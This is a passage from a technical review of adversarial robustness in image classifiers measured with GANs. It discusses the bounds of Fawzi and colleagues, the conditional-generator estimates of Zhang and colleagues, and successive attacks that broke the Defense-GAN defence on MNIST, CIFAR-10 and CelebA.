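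The study is much smaller than later work on human judgement, but the larger problem is the questions people were asked. They judged whether an image looked handwritten and which version was closer to the original, but not which digit it now showed. A neatly written 3 made from a 5 would therefore pass as handwritten. One published example comes close to this. Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet classify it as a 3, and a 5 without that stroke does begin to look like a 3.

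### Close in code, far apart in pixels

Zhao and colleagues chose code distance because they expected it to track changes in an image's meaning better than pixel distance. They considered pixel distance a poor measure because shifting or rotating a picture slightly can change many pixel values without changing what it shows.

There is a mathematical link between the two distances, but it works in only one direction. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, use the inequality

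‖G(z₁) − G(z₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖z₁ − z₂‖,

where L is a constant that depends on the generator. A small change of code therefore cannot change the image by more than L times as much. The inequality sets no minimum, so a large change of code may hardly alter the image. If L is large, it also allows a small change of code to alter the image a great deal.

In trained GANs, moving the code changes the image much faster in some directions than in others. Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018), in *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, measured how fast the pixels change as the code moves in each direction, using a GAN trained on MNIST. They report the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest squared rates, which ranged from about 12 to 20 depending on the starting code. If these are natural logarithms, a tiny step of the same size changes the pixels at least 400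 times as much in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive one, and about 22,000 times as much at some codes.

Minimising code distance can therefore miss the nearest mislabelled image. Suppose that a step of length 1 in the code changes the image by 10 in direction A and by 0.1 in direction B. The label flips after a step of 0.5 in direction A, which changes the image by 5, or after a step of 2 in direction B, which changes it by 0.2. The step in direction A is shorter, but the resulting image is 25 times as far from the original. Minimising code distance favours directions in which the image changes quickly, even though the nearest mislabelled image often lies in a direction in which it changes slowly.

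Random sampling hides this problem but does not solve it. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, used LPIPS, the distance fitted to human judgements, to measure how quickly the image changes along different code directions in several larger GANs. The squared rates of change spanned five to ten orders of magnitude, and a few directions accounted for most of the change. But a random direction mixes all of these directions, so any two random directions change the image at roughly similar rates. In one GAN whose squared rates spanned over six orders of magnitude, random directions typically varied by less than one order of magnitude. Code distance may therefore be a tolerable guide to image distance among the samples Zhao and colleagues drew. However, their search would almost never try a direction that barely changes the image, and some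 of the nearest misclassified images may lie in those directions.

Code distance can also hide a large difference between classifiers. Buzhinsky and colleagues compared two face classifiers, one trained normally and one trained on noisy images. When the search could change pixels freely, it had to move about 3.5 times as far to fool the noise-trained classifier. When it changed codes instead, the mean change needed was almost the same, 0.096 for the noise-trained classifier and 0.097 for the ordinary one. The images found by the code search were still farther from their originals in pixel distance for the noise-trained classifier.

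### When a church becomes a tower

The second set of images was harder. Zhao and colleagues took 126,227 photographs each of churches and towers, shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels, and trained a GAN with codes of 128 numbers. Their classifier labeled only 71.3% of test images correctly, compared with about half for random guessing.

The search changed the classifier's label from "church" to "tower" by sharpening a roof, narrowing the buildings or turning a tree into a tower. It changed the label of an Eiffel Tower picture to "church" by narrowing the tower and turning a woman into a building. These changes look natural, as Zhao and colleagues intended, but a picture in which a tree has become a tower now contains a tower, so it is hard to call the label "tower" a mistake.

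The classifier's low accuracy causes another problem. The search never checks whether the classifier labeled the original image correctly. If the classifier was wrong, then with only two classes, any change in its answer makes it right, unless the true label has changed too. The classifier would start out wrong on more than a quarter of originals drawn at random from the test set.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume small changes keep an image in its class, and that after large changes an image can appear to belong to another class. They note that gradient methods have the same problem when their changes are large. They saw this happen only with classifiers that needed much larger changes, so they consider the search still useful for comparing classifiers.

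The last point is a fair defence of the ranking, but it doesn't mean that the individual images are errors. The comparison with gradient methods is weaker. With those methods, the user can set a small limit on the change and accept that the attack may fail. The first algorithm has no such limit and keeps widening its search radius until the classifier's answer changes, so it will eventually return a "natural adversarial example" even for a classifier that makes no mistakes.

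This may have happened on MNIST, judging by some of the distances. Buzhinsky and colleagues used a separate generator for each digit and needed mean code changes equivalent to 2.4 to 3.0, on the scale where LeNet needed 1.61. They followed gradients, which should have given them shorter distances. One explanation is that a generator trained on every digit can turn a 5 into a 3, which a generator trained only on 5s cannot easily do. This is weak evidence, because their generators, classifiers and starting codes were also different.

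Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the objective Zhao and colleagues minimise is equivalent to that of a method for counterfactual explanations, if both use the same generator and inverter and every feature can change. People use counterfactual explanations to learn what would have to be different for a decision to go their way, for instance how a rejected loan applicant could qualify. In that case the decision is supposed to change, because the applicant's situation has changed.

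## Measuring the distance to a changed label with a GAN

Zhao, Dua and Singh minimised how far a code had to move. Fawzi and colleagues also searched a GAN's codes, but they measured the distance in pixel space and proved an upper limit on it that holds for every possible classifier. Their starting images came from the GAN itself, so each had an exact code and there was no inversion gap.

### Two distances and one algorithm

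For a generated image x = G(z) and a classifier h, Fawzi and colleagues define two distances. The in-distribution robustness is the distance to the nearest generated image with another predicted label:

r_in(x) = min ‖G(z′) − x‖ over codes z′, subject to h(G(z′)) ≠ h(x).

The unconstrained robustness allows any image x′, whether or not the GAN can make it:

r_unc(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖ over images x′, subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x).

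They estimated these distances with an algorithm from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). It exploits the fact that the distance to a flat boundary has an exact formula:

1. At the current image, approximate each label's score by a linear function. The boundaries between labels then become flat.
2. For every other label, take the gap between its score and the current label's score, and divide it by the length of that gap's gradient. The result is the distance to the flat boundary.
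3. Move straight to the nearest boundary.
4. Repeat until the label changes, then multiply the total change by 1.02 to make sure that it crosses the boundary.

Suppose that label A's score is 2 points below the current label's, and the gradient of that gap has length 10. Label B's score is only 1 point below, but the gradient of its gap has length 2. The boundaries are then 0.2 and 0.5 away, so DeepFool moves toward A even though B has the higher score.

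DeepFool has no multiplier to tune and usually needs fewer than three steps. For a small MNIST network, it found changes averaging 0.20 of the image's norm in 110 milliseconds each. An older penalty method took over four seconds and found changes of 0.25. But DeepFool is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say it may miss the smallest change, so its distances are upper limits on the smallest distance.

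Fawzi and colleagues do not explain how they adapted DeepFool to codes. The simplest way would be to treat the generator and classifier as one network that maps codes to labels. DeepFool would then look for the smallest change in the code that changes the label, but the resulting pixel distance could be well above r_in. Looking for the smallest pixel distance instead would also require a linear approximation of the generator at each step.

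### A ceiling for every classifier

Theorem 1 in their paper assumes that codes are normally distributed and that the generator is smooth, meaning that two codes a distance t apart produce images at most L · t apart. (The full theorem allows other limits than L · t, including some that let the generator jump between disconnected groups of images.) Let pᵢ be the share of generated images that the classifier labels i, and let aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ). Then the share of generated images with r_in at most η is at least

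Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + η/L) − Φ(aᵢ)].

The proof has four steps:

1. Choose a label i and consider all the codes that lead to any other label. Together they have probability 1 − pᵢ, which equals Φ(aᵢ).
2. Enlarge this set by adding every code within distance t of it. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s, the enlarged set has probability at least Φ(aᵢ + t). Half-spaces grow the least, much as caps do on a sphere.
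3. The added codes all lead to label i, and each has a code with another label within distance t. Their probability is at least Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ).
4. Set t = η/L. By the smoothness assumption, the corresponding images are at most η apart. Adding up the labels gives the theorem.

If the classifier assigns no label to more than half of the images, the sum is at least 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2). For η = 2L, this is 1 − 1.253 × 0.135, or 0.83. So for any such classifier, at least 83% of generated images have another generated image with a different label within a distance of 2L.

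Whether 2L is a small distance depends on the generator. A code of 100 normally distributed numbers has a length of about 10. If images are scaled to have the same typical norm, 2L is a fifth of an image's norm when L is 1. When L is 5, 2L equals the whole norm, and the result is of little use.

The ceiling is lower when there are more labels. At least half of all codes lie within 0.67 of a label change with two equally common labels, and within 0.36 with ten. These figures are exact if the boundaries between labels are flat and parallel in the space of codes, which is possible for two labels. Otherwise the label changes can be much closer. Fawzi and colleagues describe a classifier that divides the codes into unit cubes and labels them like a checkerboard. With 100-number codes, at least 63% lie within 0.01 of a label change, compared with 0.8% for a single flat boundary through the centre.

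Theorem 1 applies to any way of labeling the generated images, including the correct one. Unlike the sphere theorem of Gilmer and colleagues, it doesn't start from an error rate.

Fawzi and colleagues conclude from this that if a smooth generator with long codes described natural images well, small changes would also alter what people see in most of them. So if people are robust to small changes, natural images can't come from such a generator. One alternative they suggest is a generator that uses a different function for each class, so that the images can change abruptly between classes.

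### Why the two distances need differ only by a factor of two

Although r_unc can be far smaller than r_in, Theorem 2 shows how to modify any classifier so that its r_unc is at least half of the original's r_in. The modification is to project each input onto the generator's range before classifying it. The proof takes three lines:

1. Let x be a generated image, x′ any image to which the modified classifier gives another label, and x\* the generated image nearest to x′. Since x is also a generated image, ‖x\* − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖.
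2. By the triangle inequality, ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x\*‖ ≤ 2‖x − x′‖.
3. The original classifier labels x and x\* differently, so ‖x − x\*‖ ≥ r_in(x), and therefore ‖x − x′‖ ≥ r_in(x)/2.

The modification doesn't change any of the classifier's answers on generated images, so accuracy on them stays the same. However, the proof requires the exact nearest generated image, and no practical inversion method is guaranteed to find it.

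The proof also requires x to be a generated image. For real images, Fawzi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the mean of r_unc that includes an extra term for the mismatch between generated and real images. This term may be large, since *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) reports that GANs reproduce their training images about ten times less accurately than their own samples.

### What the measurements found

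Fawzi and colleagues trained GANs with 100-number codes on two colour image datasets, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10, and measured the distance to a changed label for three classifiers on each. The distances below are 25th percentiles, so a quarter of the generated images change label within the distance shown. Code distances are fractions of a typical code's norm, and pixel distances are fractions of a typical image's norm.

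| SVHN | Ceiling | LeNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | – | 11% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Code distance | 0.016 | 0.0061 | 0.0061 | 0.0066 |
| Pixel distance, generated images only | 0.36 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Pixel distance, any image | 0.36 | 0.0039 | 0.011 | 0.014 |

| CIFAR-10 | Ceiling | VGG | Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
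| Error rate | – | 5.5% | 3.9% | 16.0% |
| Code distance | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 |
| Pixel distance, generated images only | 0.10 | 0.0048 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Pixel distance, any image | 0.10 | 0.00023 | 0.00020 | 0.0020 |

For VGG, the distance to the nearest image with a changed label is about 21 times as large when the search is restricted to generated images (0.0048 instead of 0.00023). Most of the nearest images with a changed label must therefore be ones that the GAN can't make. Adversarial training increased the Wide ResNet's distance tenfold in the unrestricted search but only 1.4-fold among generated images, which reduced the ratio between the two distances from about 30 to about 4.

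On SVHN, the gap narrows from 8.5 times for LeNet to 2.2 times for ResNet-101. Fawzi and colleagues link this to Theorem 2 and suggest that more complex classifiers come closer to the factor of two. The CIFAR-10 results don't support this as a general rule, because the ordinary Wide ResNet has a wider gap than VGG. Theorem 2 shows that a classifier with a small gap exists, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

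The exact size of the gaps is uncertain because all the measured distances are upper limits. Searching through a generator is harder than changing pixels directly, so the in-distribution distances may be more exaggerated than the pixel distances.

The unconstrained CIFAR-10 distances are also surprisingly small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had measured a mean of 0.023 for another network on real CIFAR-10 photographs, a hundred times the 25th percentile for VGG. A 25th percentile is usually below the mean, and a GAN's images may be more ambiguous than photographs, but it is unclear whether these two factors explain so large a difference.

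Accuracy does not reliably predict these distances. The least accurate of the three CIFAR-10 networks has the largest distances in every row, and on SVHN the code distance hardly changes while the error rate falls from 11% to 4.2%. The correlation between accuracy and code distance that Zhao and colleagues found on MNIST therefore does not hold on every dataset.

### How much the ceiling leaves unexplained

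Readers can check the code ceiling of 0.016 by hand. With ten equally common labels, the sum in Theorem 1 reaches 25% at a code distance of 0.158, and dividing that distance by a typical code length of 10 gives 0.016. This ceiling doesn't depend on the generator's smoothness.

The pixel ceilings depend on the generator's smoothness, which Fawzi and colleagues had to estimate. They drew 100 random codes and used gradient ascent to search for the largest image change that a code change of a given size could produce. They then took a high percentile of the results instead of the maximum, and corrected the bound for the codes this left out. Gradient ascent can miss the largest change, which would make the ceiling too low, so 0.10 and 0.36 are estimates, not proven limits.

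The ceiling is about 21 times VGG's measured in-distribution distance. A factor of about 6 appears in the code distances, so it must come from the shape of VGG's label boundaries or the labels' unequal shares. The remaining factor of about 3 comes from the smoothness assumption, which treats every step as if it were in the direction that changes the image fastest. Fawzi and colleagues also suspect that this assumption makes their pixel ceiling too high. For ResNet-101 on SVHN, the factor in the code distances is roughly 2.4 and the factor from the smoothness assumption is roughly 5.

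Later classifiers have come closer to the ceiling. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) certified that a classifier built from a diffusion model labels over 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under any change with a norm below 0.25. A certificate gives a lower limit on the distance to a changed label, whereas a search gives an upper limit. If the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, an image's norm is about 28, so a change of 0.25 is 0.009 of the image's norm. That is over four times the adversarially trained network's 0.0020, although the 0.009 is for photographs and the 0.0020 is for generated images.

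Fawzi and colleagues use no true labels, so their ceiling of 0.10 applies to the distance to any changed label. Their GAN's images can change from one class to another, so the nearest label change may be correct. The nearest error may be farther away or not exist.

### Generators that supply the true label

*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses conditional generators, which take a class y as well as a code. As in *ATLAS-AL*, the requested class serves as the true label, so it can count errors instead of label flips.

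Their bound follows from the same inequality, with the codes that produce errors taking the place of the codes that produce other labels. Suppose that a classifier mislabels at least a share α of the images in every class, and that the generators stretch distances by at most L near all but a share δ of the codes. Then the share of images with no error within distance ε is at most

1 + δ − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L).

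With α = 5%, ε = L and a negligible δ, the limit is 74%. If the classifier has a 5% error rate overall but its errors can be distributed in any way, the limit rises to 92% with ten equally common classes, because errors concentrated in one class have fewer images near them.

Zhang and colleagues define the intrinsic robustness of the data as the highest share that any classifier with a given minimum error rate can achieve. To estimate its limit, they used two generators: an ACGAN trained on MNIST, with codes of 100 numbers, and BigGAN, a larger model with codes of 120 numbers. They took ten ImageNet classes from BigGAN, shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, and called this collection ImageNet10.

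For each class, they estimated L by drawing 1,000 codes, sampling 2,000 neighbours within distance 0.5 of each, and recording the fastest rate at which the image changed with the code. The estimates include 7.8 for the digit 3 and 14.5 for jeeps. An ordinary GAN trained on all the digits together gave 27.0, because its images also change from one digit to another.

Zhang and colleagues found that, with L = 27.0, the bound of Fawzi and colleagues was vacuous at distances below 3.0 because it allowed a robustness above 100%. This finding applies to the simplified inequality, but with ten equally common labels, the full sum in Theorem 1 still implies that at least 18% of images are within 3.0 of a label change.

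Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random neighbours underestimates L, because these neighbours rarely lie in the direction where the image changes fastest. A larger L would raise their ceilings further above what real classifiers achieve.

They measured that gap by training classifiers on generated images and attacking them on 10,000 others, with up to 100 steps and complete freedom to change pixels. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness, and LP-Certify trains a network to have provable guarantees. The table gives the percentage of images still labelled correctly:

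| Data | Classifier | No attack | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated MNIST | LP-Certify | 88.3 | 74.0 | 51.1 | 23.5 |
| Generated MNIST | Adversarial training | 97.2 | 93.1 | 83.5 | 58.9 |
| Generated MNIST | TRADES | 98.3 | 94.8 | 81.8 | 57.7 |
| Generated MNIST | Ceiling | – | 98.2 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| ImageNet10 | Adversarial training | 82.1 | 67.8 | 47.1 | 23.4 |
| ImageNet10 | TRADES | 83.4 | 68.5 | 49.1 | 27.8 |
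| ImageNet10 | Ceiling | – | 83.5 | 81.8 | 80.0 |

The ceilings assume error rates of 1.5% for the digits and 15% for ImageNet10, close to those of the best classifiers. At ε = 3 on ImageNet10, the ceiling is still 80.0%, while the best classifier reaches 27.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that something other than the geometry behind the bound must explain why such small changes alter the label, or that much more robust classifiers are possible.

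### Projecting generated images onto the error set

A ceiling can also be far from the measured robustness because the bound itself is loose. To test this, Zhang and colleagues searched for errors among generated images only. Of the studies covered here so far, this comes closest to a literal projection of GAN samples onto an error set. They minimised

‖G(z, y) − x‖ + λ · loss(h(G(z, y)), y),

where y stays fixed at the original's class and the loss is low when the classifier gives another label. The multiplier λ starts at 1.0. The search lowers it after finding an error and raises it after a failure, for five rounds of binary search. Each round has a budget of 10,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent, so a batch of images can use 50,000 steps in all.

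The objective has no distance limit. Zhang and colleagues searched for the nearest error they could find, then counted only errors within ε of the original image. They considered keeping the image within ε throughout the search, but the limit applies to pixels and the search changes the generator's input codes, so there is no simple way to move an image back within the limit.

The starting code also mattered. For ImageNet10, they started from the code that had produced the image, because inversion often couldn't get within ε of the image. For the digits, they started from a random code and first minimised the distance to the image. They report that this worked better than starting from the original code, even though the original code reproduces the image exactly.

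In every setting, the classifiers were much more robust to generated errors than to unrestricted pixel changes, and their robustness to generated errors was closer to the ceiling. The difference was clearest on ImageNet10. This agrees with the gaps Fawzi and colleagues found, this time with true labels.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these measurements also give a lower limit on the intrinsic robustness. Suppose we correct all of a classifier's answers except its errors on generated images. The new classifier has the same error rate on generated images, and all its remaining errors lie within the generator's range, so changing pixels freely can't reach errors outside that range. With true labels, the factor of two in Theorem 2 disappears. But nobody could build this classifier without already knowing the right answer for every image.

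This argument requires the true in-distribution robustness. Zhang and colleagues count an image as robust whenever the search finds no error within ε, but the search could miss one, so the supposed lower limit may be too high.

Mistakes by the generator would have the opposite effect. An image that no longer looks like class y could count as a classifier error, making the classifiers look less robust than they are.

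### Limits measured without a generator

The upper bounds above describe generated images, and Prescott and colleagues object that these may differ from real ones. Mahloujifar and colleagues instead estimated intrinsic robustness from real images, by searching for error sets that have as few other images nearby as possible.

For limits on each pixel value, they grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, enclosed the clusters in boxes and treated everything outside as the error set, so that errors lie far from most images. For Euclidean distance, they built the error set from balls centred on training images, each time adding the ball that brought the fewest new images within reach of an error. They proved that both kinds of set approach the true optimum as the number of shapes and images grows, if one can find the best set of each kind, which their clustering method doesn't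 guarantee.

On MNIST with Euclidean distance, the difference from trained networks was large. One set contained 1.08% of the test images, and only 2.12% of the test images were in the set or within 1.5 of it. For a robust network with a 1.00% error rate, 20% of images were within 1.5 of an error.

Prescott and colleagues tested the box method on data for which they knew the answer. They drew points with 784 normally distributed coordinates and allowed each coordinate to change by up to 1. If an error set contains 5% of the points, at least 25.95% of the points must then be in the set or able to reach it through such changes. The box method estimated this minimum at 89.75%, while their own method, which uses half-spaces, estimated it at 26.37%.

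The better method also changed the conclusion for MNIST, where the box method had made an adversarially trained network look nearly optimal. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.3, Prescott and colleagues found a half-space that contained 1.25% of the images, and only 1.75% were either in it already or could be moved into it by such a change.

These sets can place errors anywhere, regardless of what the images show. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that leading classifiers tend to make errors on images whose correct label is itself uncertain. Considering only error sets with high label uncertainty gave more accurate estimates of intrinsic robustness than ignoring the labels.

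## A pixel limit enforced by an adjustable penalty: the test of Defense-GAN

Fawzi and colleagues proved that a classifier is harder to fool if it first replaces each input with the nearest generated image, but their proof requires finding that image exactly. Defense-GAN, a defence from 2018, finds it only approximately. Attempts to break Defense-GAN led to a search for the worst mistake within a fixed limit on pixel distance. The search enforces the limit with a penalty and adjusts the penalty's multiplier as it runs.

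### The defence and its claims

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) trained a Wasserstein GAN on clean images. To classify an image x, the system draws 10 random codes z and takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖². The classifier then labels the resulting image G(z) instead of x. The noise patterns that ordinary attacks add should lie outside the generator's range, so replacing x with a generated image should remove them.

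Taking more steps reproduces clean images better, but after a certain point accuracy on attacked images falls because the generated image starts to copy the noise too.

On MNIST, one classifier labelled 99.7% of clean test images correctly, but only 14.1% after a Carlini–Wagner attack. With Defense-GAN in front of it, the classifier labelled 98.9% correctly under attack, even though the attacker knew the whole defence, including its random starting codes. Samangouei and colleagues attributed this resistance partly to the loop of 200 steps, since an attacker who follows gradients must trace each pixel's effect back through every step. They also used the distance between an image and its projection to detect attacks.

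Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, had independently built nearly the same defence. Theirs usually took more than 2,000 steps and rejected any image too far from its projection. They also saw that a misclassified image within the generator's range would get past this defence, because an exact projection would leave the image unchanged and the distance check would not reject it.

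### Errors inside the generator's range

The Carlini–Wagner attack has no distance limit, so it should eventually fool any classifier on every image. But in the published results, it fooled the weakest model defended by Defense-GAN on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, concluded that the long loop had spoiled the attack's gradients and that the classifier's errors were still there.

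Their first search avoids the loop by changing the code directly. It minimises nearly the same penalty objective as the search by Zhang and colleagues,

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · loss(G(z)),

but keeps the weight c fixed. The search starts from the inverted image and takes 50,000 steps, which takes less than a minute per digit. It succeeded every time, at a mean distance of about 2.1. Fooling the same classifier by changing pixels freely required a mean distance of 1.45.

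The ratio of 1.46 is much smaller than the 21 and 30 that Fawzi and colleagues found for two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, even though the distance of 2.1 also includes the inversion gap. On these digits, staying within the generator's range did little to hinder the attacker. But Athalye and colleagues assumed that the digit's true label had not changed, although their generator could make all ten digits.

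These images did not defeat Defense-GAN, although they would have defeated an exact projection. Defense-GAN's gradient descent starts from random codes and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it often turns a generated image into a slightly different one, which the classifier may label correctly.

For a second attack, Athalye and colleagues ran the real projection but computed the gradient as if the projection had left the image unchanged. Each step is then slightly wrong, but many steps together can still lead to a misclassified image. This attack reduced accuracy to 55% with changes of up to about 4.0, nearly three times the mean distance needed without the defence. Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences in their study that relied on spoiled gradients, and partially broke the seventh, Defense-GAN.

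### Letting the search adjust its multiplier

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues revised their paper, with Jalal now listed first, and attacked Defense-GAN again. Their search looks for the generated image with the highest classification loss within a pixel distance ε of the original:

maximise loss(h(G(z)), y) over z, subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the true label of x. As Zhang and colleagues also found, a search over codes cannot simply move an image back within a pixel limit, so the limit has to enter through a penalty:

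max over z, min over λ ≥ 0 of: loss(h(G(z)), y) − λ · (‖G(z) − x‖² − ε²).

If the image lies within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the minimum over λ is at λ = 0, where the expression equals the loss. If the image is too far away, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers the expression without bound. The maximum over z must therefore come from an image within the limit.

The 2017 version of the paper reverses the two operations, first finding the maximum over the codes for each λ and then taking the smallest of those maxima. The result is never below the true constrained maximum, but for a neural network it can be above it.

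In practice, the search approximates both operations by alternating between two updates:

1. Move z a step in the direction that raises the expression.
2. Raise λ if the image is outside the limit, or lower it, but never below zero, if the image is inside.

The generator G(z) = (z, z²) from the two-pixel example shows why adjusting λ helps. Suppose the loss is z and the limit on the squared distance is 6, which the search reaches at z = √2 ≈ 1.41. With λ fixed at 1, the search stops at z ≈ 0.39, where the classifier is still right. With λ fixed at 0.01, it stops at z ≈ 2.87, which is far outside the limit and past the point where the true label changes. The right value of λ is about 0.07, and alternating updates converge to it if the steps are small enough. For a real network, the updates may oscillate instead of converging, and the final image can end up slightly outside the limit.

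Unlike the searches by Zhang and colleagues and by Athalye and colleagues, this one does not look for the nearest error, so its main result is the share of images on which it succeeds.

The search starts from the inverted image, which is already within the limit if the inversion gap is smaller than ε. It also restarts several times and averages over random noise. The averaging probably explains much of its success against Defense-GAN, because an error is more likely to remain after an inexact projection if the classifier also mislabels nearby images.

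Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3%, or to 5% with its original settings of 200 steps and 10 restarts. The earlier figure of 55% was therefore mostly due to a weak attack.

### Searching for pairs of images

A search that starts from a test image finds only errors near images that somebody has collected. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a search with no fixed original, which changes two codes at once:

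maximise ‖p(G(z)) − p(G(z′))‖² over z and z′, subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ D.

Here p is the list of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the labels. The limit D has to be large enough to cover every attack on the defended classifier. Suppose that a real image x lies within η of the generator's range, that an attacker changes it by at most ε to make x′, and that G(z) and G(z′) are the exact projections of x and x′. The limit then follows in three steps:

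1. G(z) is at most η from x, and x is at most ε from x′. By the triangle inequality, G(z) is at most η + ε from x′.
2. G(z′) is the generated image nearest to x′, so it is no farther from x′ than G(z) is. Its distance from x′ is therefore also at most η + ε.
3. By the triangle inequality again, G(z) and G(z′) are at most 2η + 2ε apart.

For example, if η is 0.5 and ε is 1.5, D is 4. If the projection is exact, any successful attack on the classifier behind it produces two generated images within this distance that the classifier classifies differently. The defence would therefore be secure if no such pair existed. A pair can exist even when the defence is secure, because it may be far from any real image that an attacker would start from. Ilyas and colleagues call the search for such pairs an "overpowered" attack.

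A changed label is weak evidence of a fault in this search, because a smooth generator that makes both men's and women's faces also makes borderline ones, and even a perfect classifier must give different labels to some nearly identical borderline images. The search therefore maximises the difference between the probabilities the classifier assigns to the two images. A well-calibrated classifier would give both borderline images about 50%, so a jump from near certainty in one label to near certainty in the other is a fault.

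Ilyas and colleagues similarly define an adversarial example as a pair of inputs that a reasonable person would put in the same class but for which the classifier's outputs differ significantly. This definition does not require either image to have a clear true label.

### Results on faces

They tested the pair search on a classifier that labels faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as male or female. The generator was a GAN that produces each image from a code of 128 numbers. Each image had 12,288 values between −1 and 1, and the two images in a pair were supposed to be at most about 1.57 apart. Because the penalty enforces this limit only approximately, they accepted pairs up to about 2.5 apart.

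After 10,000 iterations, 93% of the pairs met the limit. The classifier gave the two images different labels in 57% of those pairs, or about 53% of all pairs. Ilyas and colleagues measured the change in confidence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they differ more. The mean was 2.47, which is about the value for a pair in which the classifier gives "female" a probability of 99% for one image and 8% for the other.

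The two images in a pair often differed in small but relevant ways, such as a trace of facial hair or wider eyes. Many images had features of both sexes, and people would often have found the class ambiguous. Few of these pairs can therefore count as clear errors in E, but the pairs show that the classifier was far too confident near its boundary.

None of the pairs received different labels after projection. Gradient descent did not recover the exact codes z and z′, and misclassified images were apparently so rare that a slightly different code usually did not produce one. Ilyas and colleagues did not want the security of their defence to depend on this chance effect. The later attack on Defense-GAN justified their caution by succeeding despite the inexact projection.

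The revised paper still states that no pair fooled the complete system. This is hard to reconcile with one of its tables, which lists the classifier's accuracy under the overpowered attack as 0% even with the projection in place. The table may assume an exact projection or refer to a stronger version of the search.

### Training on the pairs

Ilyas and colleagues then used the pairs to retrain the classifier. At each training step, they ran 500 steps of the pair search to find a batch of bad pairs, then adjusted the classifier to reduce

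w · ‖p(G(z)) − p(G(z′))‖² + (1 − w) · (classification loss on real images),

where w sets the balance between the two aims. The first term needs no true label. It only penalises the classifier for treating two nearby images differently, so an ambiguous face does no harm. Ordinary adversarial training would give the changed image the original's label, which could be wrong if the change had altered what the image shows.

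After retraining, they repeated the search for 10,000 iterations. All the pairs met the pixel limit, but only 22% received different labels, and the mean divergence fell from 2.47 to 0.08. The divergence is about 0.08 when the classifier gives "female" a probability of 60% for one image and 40% for the other. Some pairs near the classifier's decision boundary must still receive different labels, but the probabilities now changed gradually.

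Accuracy on clean photographs stayed at 97% without the projection. With the projection, it rose from 84% to 90%, perhaps because the inexact copies of faces no longer changed the classifier's output so abruptly.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried standard attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 0.1. One was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps towards higher loss and moves the image back inside the limit. Against PGD, retraining raised the accuracy of the classifier with projection from 62% to 75%. Against the simpler fast gradient sign method, retraining lowered it from 80% to 77%. The 80% also appears in the 2017 version, where the attack targeted the classifier alone, so these figures probably do not measure the complete defence.

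On MNIST, combining the search with ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD attack at L2 distance 1.5 from 91.88% to 96.26%, so the classifier mislabeled fewer than half as many attacked images as before.

### Later tests of the defence

Later work has supported the finding that Defense-GAN was weaker than it first appeared. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, attacked the defense with a search that follows gradients through the projection. They let the projection finish, take five steps backwards to retrace its last part, and then run forwards again. The gradient passes through only those five steps, which avoids the problem with the long loop.

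Their search minimises an objective that includes a penalty, and it sets the penalty's multiplier by binary search. It runs once from the original image and once from a nearby mislabelled image within the generator's range, then keeps the closer result. Unlike the search by Ilyas and colleagues, it can leave the generator's range.

Chen, Xie and Zhu compared this search with the second attack by Athalye and colleagues, using classifiers that distinguish the digits 3 and 5. The table gives the mean distance at which each attack fooled Defense-GAN. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the distances are twice what they would be on a scale from 0 to 1.

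| Numbers in the code | Attack by Athalye and colleagues | Attack by Chen, Xie and Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.60 | 5.76 |
| 16 | 9.24 | 5.64 |
| 32 | 7.13 | 5.57 |

With the shortest codes, the older attack overstated the distance to an error by at least a factor of two. The attack relies on an image and its projection being nearly the same, but a generator with short codes reproduces images poorly. The older attack would therefore have made the weakest generator seem to give the best protection.

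Chen, Xie and Zhu also found that the projection turned many of the attacked images into ambiguous generated images that belonged to no class. They attribute this to "holes" in the generator's code space, meaning codes that produce images unlike the training data. Keeping the codes close to the distribution used in training did not remove the problem.

These holes make it harder to decide which part of the system caused an error. Suppose an attacked image still clearly shows a 3, but the projection turns it into something between a 3 and a 5. If the classifier labels the result "5", the complete system has made an error. But the generated image has no clear right label, so it need not be in the classifier's error set.

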